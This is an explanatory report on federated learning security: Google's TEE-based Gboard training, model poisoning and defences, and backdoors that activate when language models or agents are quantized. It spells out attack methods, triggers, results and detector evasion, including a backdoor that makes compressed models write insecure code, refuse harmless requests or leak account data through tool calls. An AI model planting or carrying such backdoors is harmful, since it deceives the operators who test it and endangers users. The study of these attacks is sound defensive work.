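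For new words, the approved program caps how many words each phone can contribute, adds up the counts, adds noise and drops every word below a threshold. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, while the letter-by-letter method took weeks. Van Overveldt and Ramage also report a better privacy guarantee, which researchers measure with ε (epsilon), where lower is better. The new ε is ln 3 per phone per week, which means roughly that one phone's data can make any result at most three times as likely. The old ε was 10 per phone per day, which allows a factor of about 22,000. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the old guarantee held even against a server that read every upload, since phones added the noise themselves, while the new one holds only if the TEE works as intended.

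Recorder is a voice-recording app on Google's Pixel phones. Its developers wanted to learn what people use it for, such as reminders or business meetings, without reading their transcripts. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that phones upload some encrypted transcripts if their owners have turned on "Improve for everyone". Inside the TEE, Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, sorts the transcripts into topics, and only totals with added noise leave the TEE. Developers can change what they ask Gemma without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the system adds noise to the totals whatever the question. Tandon says in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that the system runs on ordinary processors without AI accelerators and handles batches of up to about 100,000 inputs.

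SafetyCore is an Android service that runs models on the phone to detect unwanted content. Google wants to know how often the models' warnings are right, so that developers can adjust the thresholds. Gascón and Raykova present a form of secure aggregation for this, in which each phone sends its measurement in a single encrypted message. The server can add up the messages without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold parts of the information needed to decrypt the total, and only this total is revealed, with noise added. It is unclear how far the deployment had got by May 2026, because Gascón and Raykova write both that Google is using the system and that SafetyCore "will leverage" it, and they give no results.

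In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage expected training to follow "soon". That December, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to privacy-preserving synthetic data, still called it a promising frontier. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported that Google now trains Gboard models this way in production.

In the new design, phones no longer train the model. They upload encrypted training data once, and programs in server TEEs compute the updates, average them and add the noise. The raw data therefore leaves the phone, which it never did in the original design. Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition it proposed in 2024 that is based on the owner's control over the data rather than on where the computing happens.

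Having all the uploads in one place makes it possible to control how often each phone's data is used. For the Japanese model, the server gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used each one about once, so being online at odd hours did not give a phone extra influence. For an English model, the program could schedule each phone into at most 3 of 5,000 rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The old system had allowed up to 8 rounds, as little as 561 apart. The new schedule reduced each phone's influence on the model, so the program needed less noise to hide it. Training must finish before the keys expire. With 30-day keys, six days of collecting leave 24 for training.

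Google then tested the English model on Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. People typed as fast with it as with the existing production model and corrected suggestions about as often. The privacy loss, measured in zCDP (lower is better), was 0.215 compared with 0.641, and training took three weeks instead of two months. All of these measurements are Google's own. The largest model Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters, a sixtieth of the size of the smallest model in the 250-document poisoning study.

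### What the attestation covers

Under the old design, a phone's owner could, with a lot of effort, inspect the software on the phone but not the software on the server. Under the new design, the phone checks the server automatically. Outsiders can also rebuild the published programs from source and compare the hashes, following instructions from Google. An insider who wanted to alter the training program would have to publish the altered version or break the TEE.

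But Google designed these proofs for privacy, and they are weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with the model. In the system Daly and colleagues describe, the operator can feed in settings and other information while the program runs, including a secret step that transforms each person's data before training. Auditors can see where the program uses these inputs, but not what they contain. This doesn't weaken privacy, because the noise protects each person whatever the inputs are. It does seem to leave the model open to poisoning, since a secret step that rewrites people's sentences could presumably corrupt the training without invalidating any privacy proof.

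The attestation also covers only what happens inside the TEE. The program outputs the trained model to the operator in readable form, before it is compressed, tested and delivered. Someone could change the weights during those later steps without altering the training record, so the finished file needs its own signature.

### When the hardware leaks

All of this depends on the TEE, and Google is fairly open about the TEE's weaknesses. One is side channels, which are things an attacker can observe without breaking any encryption, such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory a program touches. Gascón and Raykova write that researchers regularly find new side channels in TEEs and that more will follow. In Tandon's slides, a footnote to the word "Confidentiality" reads "With known attacks on current hardware".

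Eichner and colleagues left side channels and physical attacks on the processor out of the first version's scope. They defend the design by arguing that an attack would require both that the hardware fail and that somebody who runs the platform exploit the failure. That argument is reasonable against a lone outsider, but weaker against a government that can put pressure on the company operating the data centre.

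Google's one-message protocol for SafetyCore adds a second layer of protection. The data stays encrypted even inside the TEE until the server has added it up, so an attacker who sees everything in the TEE's memory still can't find any single person's value. This works because that kind of analytics needs only a sum. The new Gboard training doesn't have this layer, because its programs must decrypt the training data to learn from it. An attacker who broke into the server could therefore find what people typed, whereas under the old design with secure aggregation they would find masked numbers.

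In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether TEEs on servers solve the privacy problem. They are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the phone. They discuss AI features in messaging apps, but the same concern applies to training that has moved from the phone to the server.

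### What the server learns about the phones

The phone gets strong evidence about the server's code, but the server has no comparable evidence about the phone's data. In the original design, phones sent a token that let Google check whether a request came from a genuine client rather than a botnet. This makes it harder to simulate thousands of phones on a rented computer, but it doesn't help against an attacker who controls real phones.

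The new design rules out model poisoning by hostile phones because phones no longer send updates, although Daly and colleagues present the change as a simplification and not as a defence. A hostile phone can still poison the training data by uploading crafted data, which the server's program treats like everyone else's. Nobody can read the uploads to find the poisoned data.

The obvious next step would be to attest the phone's software too. Eichner and colleagues explain that TEEs are not widely available on phones and that the code has to run inside other companies' apps, so Google only publishes the source code for the phone's part of the system. Daly and colleagues mention that Intel's OpenFL runs TEEs at the edge, so the server can check which code produced an update before using it. Android may be moving in that direction. On 7 October 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device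 AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) announced a protected compartment on the phone for personal AI features, though it describes this as a way to protect the owner's data if the operating system is compromised.

Even a perfect check of this kind would show only that genuine software recorded what somebody typed. A person who types the same invented sentence into Gboard all day would pass it, just as the camera puts a valid signature on a photograph of an undamaged belt.

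## Malicious devices in federated learning: how much harm they can do

Under Gboard's original design, an attacker who controlled a phone could type invented sentences into it, or make it skip the training and send the server a crafted update. The second attack, called model poisoning, is possible in any system where devices compute their own updates. Researchers disagree about how serious it is. In 2018, one team argued that a single participant could take over the shared model. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) argues that many experiments exaggerate the danger. A month later, another team concluded that these systems are much less secure than people had believed.

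### Two aims and an early claim

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. Researchers call this untargeted poisoning or a Byzantine attack. A keyboard model poisoned this way would suggest wrong words to everybody, and its developers would probably notice before releasing it. Other attackers want to plant a backdoor, like the one created with the 250 poisoned documents. Ordinary tests don't reveal backdoors.

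The claim about a single participant comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018). Its attack, model replacement, exploits the way the server averages updates. With 1,000 phones, each phone's change is divided by 1,000, so an attacker who wants to move a weight by 0.02 can send a change of 20. Near the end of training the honest changes are small, so the average ends up close to the attacker's target. The paper tested the attack on a collection of small pictures and on predicting words in Reddit posts, which is close to what Gboard does. The replaced model contained the backdoor and was as accurate as before on its main task. The attack worked much better than poisoning the training data.

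A change of 20 stands out among changes of 0.02 if somebody can see it. The attacker's phone also has to take part at the right moment. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic for such reasons, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as honest devices continue training.

The best-known sceptical reply is *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues. Its co-author Daniel Ramage also co-wrote several of the Google papers on Gboard. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), which disputes its conclusion, reports that the 2021 paper found plain averaging enough to protect real systems. The 2021 paper also argued that attacks relying on coordination between many devices cost too much and risk detection.

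### Three complaints about earlier experiments

Chen and colleagues are sceptical. They object that researchers give attackers unrealistic powers, treat all devices as alike and report an attack's effect only when it is strongest.

In many experiments, an attacker controls 20 to 50 percent of the devices, and these devices take part in every round or on a schedule. In some, they can also see the honest devices' updates. Chen and colleagues consider 1 to 10 percent realistic, with the server picking devices at random.

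Experiments also tend to give every device the same mix of data, the same speed and a reliable connection. Real devices differ a lot. In one benchmark that the paper cites, an iPhone 16 Pro ran a small vision model in 1.7 milliseconds, while a Samsung Galaxy Tab S8 took 3 milliseconds. Slow devices train less in the time available, and devices with poor connections may fail to deliver their updates. An attacker's crafted update may also arrive after the server has closed the round if it takes too long to compute.

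Some backdoors work in some training rounds and fail in others, so reporting only the success rate after the final round can make an unreliable backdoor look reliable. Chen and colleagues instead average the success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, measure how much it fluctuates, and check whether the model still performs its ordinary task.

They also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning and found that 11 list no defence against poisoning. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and an academic project called Flower, offer Krum or related methods (explained below). The researchers attribute the lack of defences on most platforms to their complexity and the extra computing power and infrastructure they need. The survey covers what the software offers, which isn't necessarily what companies run. For example, Google's entry is TensorFlow Federated, a simulator, not the production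 system behind Gboard.

### How often the server picks a malicious device

To show that earlier assumptions are unrealistic, Chen and colleagues imagine 100 devices, from which the server picks 10 at random each round. An attacker would have to compromise 71 of the 100 to have a 99 percent chance that at least 4 of the 10 are malicious. That figure is right if the server can pick the same device twice in a round. If it picks 10 different devices, 69 are enough.

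An attacker might not need that much certainty. With only 10 compromised devices, about 0.8 percent of rounds would include at least 4 of them. Training on pictures in this study lasted 2,000 rounds, so that would happen about 16 times.

The paper also calculates the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row. Since each device has a 10 percent chance of being in a round, it puts the probability at 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent, and calls this "almost impossible". The figure is correct for one particular device. But if the attacker has 10 of the 100 devices, the chance that at least one of them takes part in a given round is about 67 percent, and the chance that this happens in five given consecutive rounds is about 13 percent. Over 2,000 rounds, such a run is practically certain to happen many times.

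Random selection protects even less when rounds are large, like the 6,500-phone rounds for Gboard's Japanese model. If 1 percent of the available phones were malicious, nearly every round would include between 40 and 90 of them, giving the attacker about 1 percent of the influence each time.

The number of phones does limit an attacker at that scale. About 35.5 million were available for the Japanese model, so an attacker would need 355,000 to control 1 percent. For an English model, Google's old system also let each phone take part in at most 8 rounds, so the attacker couldn't rely on the same few phones throughout. These limits support the sceptics better than the paper's own examples do. But they don't apply to a company with 40 inspection cameras, where one dishonest technician might have access to 8 of them, or 20 percent.

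### Results for six backdoor attacks

Chen and colleagues built a test system, TFLlib, and used it to compare attacks under "ideal" and "practical" conditions. They simulated 100 devices, with 10 picked per round, and made 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 percent of the devices malicious. The server combined updates by plain averaging, without any defence.

The system had six tasks. Two used images (small colour pictures and handwritten characters), two used text (news articles sorted by topic and film reviews sorted by opinion), and two used tables (67,330 hospital records and 197,324 shopping records). The researchers ran up to six backdoor attacks on each image task and four on each text or table task. TFLlib also includes ten untargeted attacks, but the paper leaves out their results because they are incomplete. The paper's evidence that researchers exaggerate the threat therefore covers only backdoors.

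Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the tasks under ideal conditions, but results varied widely under practical ones. On the hospital records, an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger remained effective, while three others, including model replacement, did much worse. On the shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several devices reached a high success rate at one share of malicious devices, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would have noticed. Increasing the share of malicious devices didn't reliably help the attacker. Several backdoors still worked well on the pictures, news and film reviews.

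The paper shows the success rates only as curves, without numbers, so it is hard to say how large the exaggeration is. It also leaves out settings such as how much of each malicious device's data was poisoned and how strongly the attacks scaled their updates, so readers can't tell whether an attack did poorly because it is weak or because it was badly tuned. Chen and colleagues rule out scaling as too conspicuous, but model replacement depends on it. If they also ruled it out for that attack, its poor results are to be expected.

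There is also some doubt about which complaint the results support. As the paper describes them, the two conditions differ in how varied the devices, connections and data are, while random selection and a small malicious share seem to apply to both. If so, attackers with at most 10 percent of the devices still did very well under random selection when the devices were alike, and differences between devices weakened them. This would support the complaint about uniform devices but not the one about unrealistic attackers.

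### Attackers that never communicate

Earlier untargeted attacks usually required the malicious devices to exchange information and agree on one crafted update. An attacker would need something like a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by a central server, and a firewall might detect its traffic. Mouri and colleagues aimed to show that this coordination is unnecessary.

In the XFED attack, each malicious device works alone. It first trains honestly, then shifts the resulting update in the opposite direction, keeping the shift small enough that the update still looks normal. It estimates what is normal from how much the shared model changed between earlier rounds, which every participant can see. All the malicious devices run the same program, so their shifts add up even though they never communicate.

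When 20 percent of the devices were malicious and the server used plain averaging, the accuracy of a model that reads handwritten digits fell from 95.0 to 13.6 percent. Guessing would give about 10 percent. Most of the tests had between 30 and 200 devices, all of which took part in every round, as a group of hospitals might. The tests also included a large simulated network in which the server picked a random 1 percent of the devices each round. There, accuracy on shopping records fell from 75.1 to 4.4 percent. Each round included at least 100 devices, enough that about a fifth of those picked were malicious every time, so random selection did not hinder the attack.

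If an attacker can control 20 percent of devices, these results contradict the view that plain averaging is safe. They don't directly contradict Chen and colleagues, who measured backdoors with at most 10 percent of devices malicious. Mouri and colleagues acknowledge that 20 percent would mean 200,000 devices in a network of a million, and suggest that malware could spread that far.

One example is malware on Android phones that waits for Gboard to train and then alters the update. Infecting 20 percent of the phones that trained the Japanese model would have meant infecting about 7 million, which seems very unlikely. The scenario also no longer applies to Gboard models trained under Google's new design. A similar attack is more plausible on a small fleet of industrial devices that all install software from the same supplier.

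### Limiting and outvoting bad updates

The simplest defence is clipping. The server measures the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and shrinks any update longer than a limit C:

clipped update = update × min(1, C / length of update)

An update made up of two changes, 3 and 4, has length 5. If the clipping limit C is 1, the server divides both changes by 5 and uses 0.6 and 0.8. With 1,000 equally weighted phones, one clipped update can move the average by at most C/1,000, however large the numbers the phone sends. Ten malicious phones can move it by at most C/100. This stops the original form of model replacement, which relied on one enormous update.

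Clipping doesn't stop small pushes from adding up over many rounds. Over 500 rounds, those ten phones could in principle push the model by 5C, although honest phones would probably undo some of that. Clipping also shrinks large updates from honest phones, which can slow training.

The phones must also be weighted equally, because federated averaging gives more weight to phones that report more examples. If 999 honest phones report 100 examples each and a malicious one claims 100,000, it gets about half the total weight. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids weighting by example counts for this reason.

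Google already limits each phone's influence on Gboard's model to provide differential privacy, so a single person can't do much harm by poisoning the model either. But this guarantee weakens as more phones work together.

Other defences replace the average. With the median, the server sorts the devices' changes to each weight and uses the middle one. If five phones send 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 9, the average is about 1.8 but the median is 0.02. Krum compares whole updates. It adds up the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and uses the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum averages several updates with the smallest totals. Both Krum methods take a lot of computing because the server has to compare every pair of updates, which means 499,500 comparisons per round for 1,000 phones.

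Mouri and colleagues tested these rules against XFED. The table shows their results for a model that recognises activities such as walking or sitting from phone sensors. The data came from 30 people, each treated as one device, and 6 of the devices were malicious.

| How the server combines updates | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under XFED |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97.0% | 36.9% |
| Median | 94.3% | 82.1% |
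| Multi-Krum | 96.5% | 86.0% |
| Clipped-Clustering | 97.1% | 52.8% |
| FLAME | 94.9% | 38.7% |
| FLTrust | 96.1% | 94.2% |

Clipped-Clustering clips the updates, sorts them into two groups and averages the larger group. FLAME discards updates that lie unusually far from the current model. Both did much worse than the median. Mouri and colleagues explain that such filters average every update they don't identify as malicious, and XFED disguises malicious updates as normal ones. The median limits the influence of extreme values without needing to identify malicious devices.

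FLTrust was the most reliable defence in their tests. The server keeps a small set of trusted examples (100 in these experiments), computes its own update from them and gives more weight to devices whose updates point in a similar direction. Across the main tests, XFED reduced accuracy under FLTrust by only 2 to 9 percentage points. But somebody has to collect trusted examples that resemble the devices' private data. Accuracy fell from 73.9 to 61.9 percent when the researchers made the trusted set for the shopping records unbalanced. They recommend Multi-Krum where no trusted set exists and fewer than 20 percent of devices are malicious.

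Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. On a set of small colour pictures, the plain average reached 86.5 percent, the median 82.4 and Multi-Krum 81.6. This is probably partly because robust rules ignore unusual but honest devices. For example, a phone whose owner writes in a rare dialect sends unusual updates that the model may need.

Zhang and colleagues try to keep honest devices whose updates differ somewhat from the rest. Their method starts from at least two devices that the operator knows to be honest. It reduces each update to a point on a plane, groups points that lie close together and keeps the group near the trusted devices. It then places artificial points around the edge of that group so that honest devices slightly further out can join it. The method doesn't assume a fixed number of attackers, which helps if malicious devices behave honestly in some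 rounds to gain trust. A factory that owns its cameras can probably vouch for two of them, but this would be harder for a keyboard company whose software runs on strangers' phones.

### Training several models and comparing them

In *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (June 2026), Behfar and Mortier look for signs of poisoning in the models instead of in the updates. The server trains several copies of a small language model at once, each with a different random group of devices, and the groups may overlap. It regularly compares the copies' weights and tests them all on the same prompts. If one copy drifts from the others, the server looks for the cause among the devices that trained it, and can restore an earlier version.

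One reason to compare models is that devices join and leave during training. Some detectors build up a history of each device's updates, but a phone that takes part in only a few rounds provides little history.

Behfar and Mortier also derive how far apart two copies should be. If malicious updates are as scattered as honest ones, the expected squared distance between two copies after one round is

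D = (2η² / n) × (S + p(1 − p)B²)

Here n is the number of devices in each group, η is the step size, S measures how much updates vary from device to device, p is the share of devices that are malicious, and B is the length of the extra push in each malicious update. If 5 percent of the devices are malicious and B² equals S, making the push about as large as the ordinary differences between devices, then p(1 − p) is 0.0475 and the squared distance grows by less than 5 percent. That increase is hard to tell from random variation, so a small group of patient attackers has a good chance of going unnoticed.

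The tests used 100 simulated devices, mostly with three copies of the model. The method's score is the probability that it rates a poisoned case as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When only a fifth of the devices were available in each round, it scored between 0.75 and 0.9 on backdoors. A detector based on device histories ended near 0.55, and one based on trimming extreme values reached 0.65 to 0.7.

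Other attacks were harder to detect. When the attacker enlarged the updates, the score peaked at around 0.8 and later fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. When malicious devices added the same small push every round, causing a slow drift, the score stayed between 0.3 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The paper doesn't explain this, but the result is consistent with its mathematics. If malicious devices all send nearly the same update, the updates vary less overall, and the copies can end up closer together than they would without an attack.

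A further test with 5 malicious devices out of 100 gave uneven results. With three copies, backdoors caused small disturbances, but the system isolated nothing. In one of three runs, it quarantined two copies because of a slow drift, the attack it had been worst at detecting in the other test. Behfar and Mortier say they have not fully tested attackers who know the method and adapt to it.

The training data was also very simple. Honest devices received prompts from a small pool of sentence openings such as "Once upon a time", and malicious ones received the same prompts with one of three trigger phrases. The researchers argue that detection depends only on the pattern of the updates, not on the richness of the text. But real users write about very different things, which would increase S and make an attack harder to detect.

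The method reportedly used less time and memory than the other detectors, and less than training with no defence. That is hard to reconcile with training three models instead of one, so the result needs an independent check. If the groups don't overlap, each model also learns from only a third of the participating devices.

### When the server can't see the updates

Most of these defences require the server to look at each device's update, but secure aggregation prevents this. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, the server saw only the total of 25. If Ben's phone had contributed 60 instead of 12, the server would have seen 73. That total might have looked odd, but the server couldn't have identified the phone responsible, clipped Ben's number or taken the median. The phones can clip their own updates before masking them, but a malicious phone can skip that step.

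*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise notes that a server can inspect individual updates only where there is no secure aggregation. It lists this inspection as something a dishonest server could do. The access that lets an honest operator look for poisoned updates thus also lets a dishonest one spy on users.

Many systems avoid the conflict by not using secure aggregation. It is missing from the listed features of 5 of the 9 industrial platforms surveyed by Chen and colleagues. They reasonably argue from this that attackers can't count on secure aggregation to hide enlarged updates, but users of those platforms also have less privacy without it.

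Comparing several models may partly get around the problem. Behfar and Mortier's server receives individual updates, but it needs only the finished models to detect that one has drifted. In principle, each group of devices could use secure aggregation separately. The server could then identify which group had a problem but not which device, and smaller groups would hide each person less well.

The server can also require each device to prove that its update is within bounds. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a number meets a condition without revealing the number. A phone would send its masked update with a proof that the length is at most C, and the server would reject the update if the proof failed. If the limit were 20, Ben's phone could no longer contribute 60. Producing the proof takes extra computation, which grows with the number of weights and is a problem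 on a small battery-powered device. The proof also only enforces clipping, so an attacker whose updates stay within the limit, as XFED's are designed to, can still produce a valid proof.

The server could instead inspect the updates inside a TEE. An approved program there would clip them, apply the median or Krum, and release only the combined result. This allows much more thorough checks than a proof of length, and Google's new system already has most of the components this needs. Of the 14 platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey, only Huawei's lists TEEs.

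Users would have to trust the hardware, which has the weaknesses that Google itself describes. The program could apply only the checks that its developers had written in advance, since no engineer could inspect a strange update. It also couldn't safely publish a list of the phones it had rejected, because the list would include honest phones with unusual text and reveal something about what their owners type.

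## Backdoors that appear when a model is compressed for a device

A trained model is often too big for the device that has to run it, so someone compresses it. If the developer tests the model only before compression, an attacker can plant behaviour that starts afterwards. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with GGUF, a popular file format for running language models on ordinary computers. One of the paper's models wrote only secure code in tests, but after conversion to GGUF, more than half of the code it wrote had security holes.

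### Different models, same compressed model

Developers usually store each of a model's weights in 16 or 32 bits. At 16 bits, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which is too much for a phone and for many laptops. Quantization to 4 bits reduces this to about 4 gigabytes. But 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software has to round each weight to one of them:

rounded weight = s × round(w / s)

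Here w is the original weight and s is the step between neighbouring values. If s is 0.1, every weight from 0.16 to 0.24 becomes 0.2. Different full-precision models can therefore turn into the same compressed model.

For example, a tiny model might add up three weights and sound an alarm if the total is above 0.65. An attacker wants the alarm to work in tests but stay silent on the device. The attacker first builds a sabotaged version, then raises the weights until the alarm works, keeping each one in the range that rounds to 0.2.

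| Version | Weights | Total | Total after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.48 (silent) | 0.6 (silent) |
| Repaired | 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.72 (alarm) | 0.6 (silent) |

The attacker publishes the repaired version. Anyone who tests it hears the alarm, and anyone who compresses it gets the sabotaged model back.

The attack works the same way on a real language model with billions of weights. The attacker trains the model to misbehave, then trains it on good examples while keeping each weight close enough to its old value that it still rounds the same way. Unlike backdoors from poisoned documents, this one can work without a trigger in the input, so it can affect everyone who uses the compressed model.

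### What made GGUF harder to attack

The same research group had demonstrated the attack in 2024 on simpler formats, where the attacker can calculate exactly how far each weight may move. In the most popular GGUF types, called k-quants, each small group of 16 or 32 weights has its own rounding step. The software tries several steps and keeps the one that causes the least rounding error. Changing one weight can therefore change the step, which affects how all the other weights in the group are rounded.

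Egashira and colleagues got around this by estimating a range that usually preserves the rounding. On simpler formats, where they could also calculate the exact range, the estimated range was about a quarter to a third as wide. It was still wide enough to hide the behaviour, so a complicated compression method is not much protection by itself.

The attacker must control the full-precision model and know which formats are popular, but doesn't need access to the conversion software or anyone's device. Converting a model takes a fair amount of computing, so volunteers often do it and upload the results for others. Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 models of this type when the paper came out. An honest volunteer could therefore upload the harmful file, which the original developer's signature doesn't cover.

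### Insecure code, refusals and advertising

The researchers attacked the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They tested nine GGUF data types, which store most weights in 2 to 6 bits. Each attack aimed to make the compressed model write insecure code, refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse, or mention McDonald's in its answers.

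Some versions targeted a single data type, and others targeted all nine at once. The table shows the results of targeting all nine for Llama, the largest model.

| Measurement | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no security hole found | 71.5% | 100% | 11–44% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21–32% |
| Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 24–86% |

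Before compression, the attacked model scored higher on security than the original, so someone choosing a coding model by its security score would have picked the attacked one.

Ordinary benchmarks did little to reveal the attack. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the code-writing model scored 65.6 percent in full precision, compared with 65.9 for the original model, and 64.8 in a common 4-bit type. At 2 bits its score fell to 52.5, which the researchers attribute largely to the heavy compression. The main results don't include the original model's scores after compression, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller losses the attack caused.

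Refusals were the least reliable of the three harms. The compressed model refused at most about a third of harmless requests. A user might also decide that it was a poor model and delete it. Insecure code seems more serious because the user may never notice it.

Another experiment weakened the safety training of four smaller chat models. The attacked models complied with at most 15 percent of the harmful requests in the test at full precision, but with 75 to 94 percent after 4-bit compression.

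The researchers' method also made a small Qwen model write insecure code when they used two other compression formats, HQQ and GPTQ. The advertising attack failed almost completely on both, with the brand name appearing in just over 1 percent of answers. The method's success therefore depends on the behaviour the attacker wants to plant as well as the compression format.

### A compression tool that adds the backdoor

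An attacker can also tamper with the software that compresses a model, rather than the model itself. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called QURA. Where normal software would usually round a weight of 0.24 down to 0.2, the tampered software can round it up to 0.3. By choosing the rounding direction for many weights, it can build a backdoor into a clean model. Testing the original model can't reveal this backdoor, because it is only added during compression.

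The attacker needs to get code into the tool, as someone did with the Ultralytics library. They could also do this through a lookalike package, a compromised conversion service or a dishonest employee. Many compression tools also require a small set of sample data from the user to measure how the model behaves. QURA used this data to plant its trigger, a small square in the corner of a picture or the words "kidding me!" in front of a text.

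At 4 bits, the attack made three kinds of image classifier give the attacker's chosen answer on 78 to 100 percent of pictures with the square. Accuracy on normal pictures was at most 1.9 percentage points lower than after compression without the attack, and sometimes higher. Against BERT, a text model, the attack succeeded 85 to 100 percent of the time.

Finer steps left less room for manipulation. With 8-bit weights, the image model ResNet-18 followed the trigger on only 35 percent of pictures in one test. In another it followed the trigger on 95 percent, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 53 to 20 percent, which any operator would notice. These results are mildly reassuring for devices with 8-bit weights, like the cement plant's camera. But a vision transformer, which has a different design, followed the trigger at least 98 percent of the time at 8 bits and lost less than half a percentage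 point of accuracy.

A well-known detector that tries to reconstruct the trigger flagged seven of the nine backdoored image models. After Chen and colleagues adapted QURA to evade this detector, the detector flagged none.

### When the user picks another format

An attacker who publishes a model doesn't control which compression method people will use. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attack still works when people use a method the attacker didn't expect. Their main example was military translation from English into Ukrainian, in which the compressed model swaps "enemy" and "ally".

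Two translation models, NLLB and M2M100, each with about 1.3 billion parameters, made none of these swaps in full precision. After an attack designed for a common 8-bit compression method, they swapped 84 and 86 percent of the terms when compressed with that method. The researchers then compressed the same models with three 4-bit methods. NLLB's rate fell to 46 percent with NF4 and to 5 percent with the other two, while M2M100's fell to about 6 percent with all three. The number of bits alone therefore doesn't predict whether a backdoor will survive.

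These figures are rough. Each result comes from a single run, and the paper also gives 56 percent for what appears to be the same combination of NLLB and the 8-bit method. The military messages were synthetic and followed templates, which probably made the swaps easier to learn.

The paper's second example was political bias in two language models with about a billion parameters. Compression shifted their summaries to the right by 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, as judged by another model. But the attack had used left-wing texts to hide the bias in full precision, so the uncompressed models may already have leaned left. The bias hardly transferred to other formats. Most of the models compressed to those formats moved past neutral to the other side, although a simple ratio suggested that at least two thirds of the bias had survived.

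Choosing the format carefully might stop an attacker who prepared for only one format, but it is weak protection against attackers who prepare for several at once, as Egashira and colleagues did with nine GGUF types.

### Agents that call tools

*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) studies what happens when compression activates a backdoor in a language model agent. Software carries out the agent's tool calls, which are structured requests such as "transfer this amount to this account", so the agent can act by itself, whereas a model that only writes text needs a person to act on its output.

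Liu and Yan assume an attacker who publishes a full-precision model and can't change the victim's software. In this version, the backdoor activates only when the model has been compressed and the input contains a trigger. The attacker therefore has to get the trigger into the agent's input and, for some harms, guess the name of a tool the victim has installed. Liu and Yan argue that the names of common tools, such as ones that send diagnostic reports, are easy to guess.

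The older method damaged the model's ability to write valid tool calls, and on harmless requests the agent produced about five calls where one was expected. Software would reject such output before anything harmful happened. AgentQ limits its changes to parts of the model that matter less for the format of a call.

The researchers tested the attack on six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and three compression methods. The attack was meant to make the compressed agent choose the attacker's tool, slip a marker into an otherwise correct call, or recommend a particular travel company. None of the attacked models did any of this in full precision. After compression, the success rate was between 76 and 100 percent, and above 90 percent in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and harm. Each figure is for the compression method that worked best for the attacker, so the attack would succeed somewhat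 less often against the average victim.

Most of the compressed agents did ordinary tasks nearly as well as the untouched models. One exception was the largest Hammer model, which chose the right tool only 71 percent as often as its original.

In a simulated banking task, the trigger made a compressed agent copy an account value from a memo into an outgoing transfer in all 20 attempts for each secret tested. The agent never did so without the trigger or at full precision.

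Liu and Yan also served the same model file through two connections. The model behaved normally on the connection that ran it in full precision, but carried out the attack on the one that compressed it to 4 bits while loading. A hash check on the file would have passed in both cases. On a device that compresses a model while loading it, the loading settings need as much protection as the weights.

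### A small add-on to a trusted model

In the GGUF and agent attacks, the victim downloads a complete model from the attacker. A careful company might avoid this by taking its base model from a well-known developer and adding only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises the model for one task. Li, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) that the adapter alone can be enough for an attack.

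The company tests W + A but runs Q(W) + A, where W is the base model's weights, A is the adapter's contribution and Q is compression. The adapter stays in full precision, so the two versions differ only by the base model's rounding errors. Since the base model is public, the attacker can calculate those errors in advance and train the adapter so that the model gives one answer when they are present and another when they are absent.

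Li and colleagues tried this with three base models and tasks. One adapter was supposed to recognise unsafe requests, one to judge the mood of financial news, and one to choose a function for a program to run. After compression, the first labelled a chosen kind of unsafe request as safe, the second labelled negative news as neutral, and the third chose the attacker's function. The topic itself was the trigger, so no special word was needed.

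With the uncompressed base, the safety adapter wrongly passed 7.3 percent of the targeted requests, the same share as a clean adapter. Across five 4-bit methods, that share rose to between 48 and 94 percent. The finance attack succeeded in 94 to 100 percent of cases and the function attack in 88 to 98 percent. GPTQ, one of the five methods, had reduced AgentQ's success to zero in a small test, so a method that stops one attack may not stop another.

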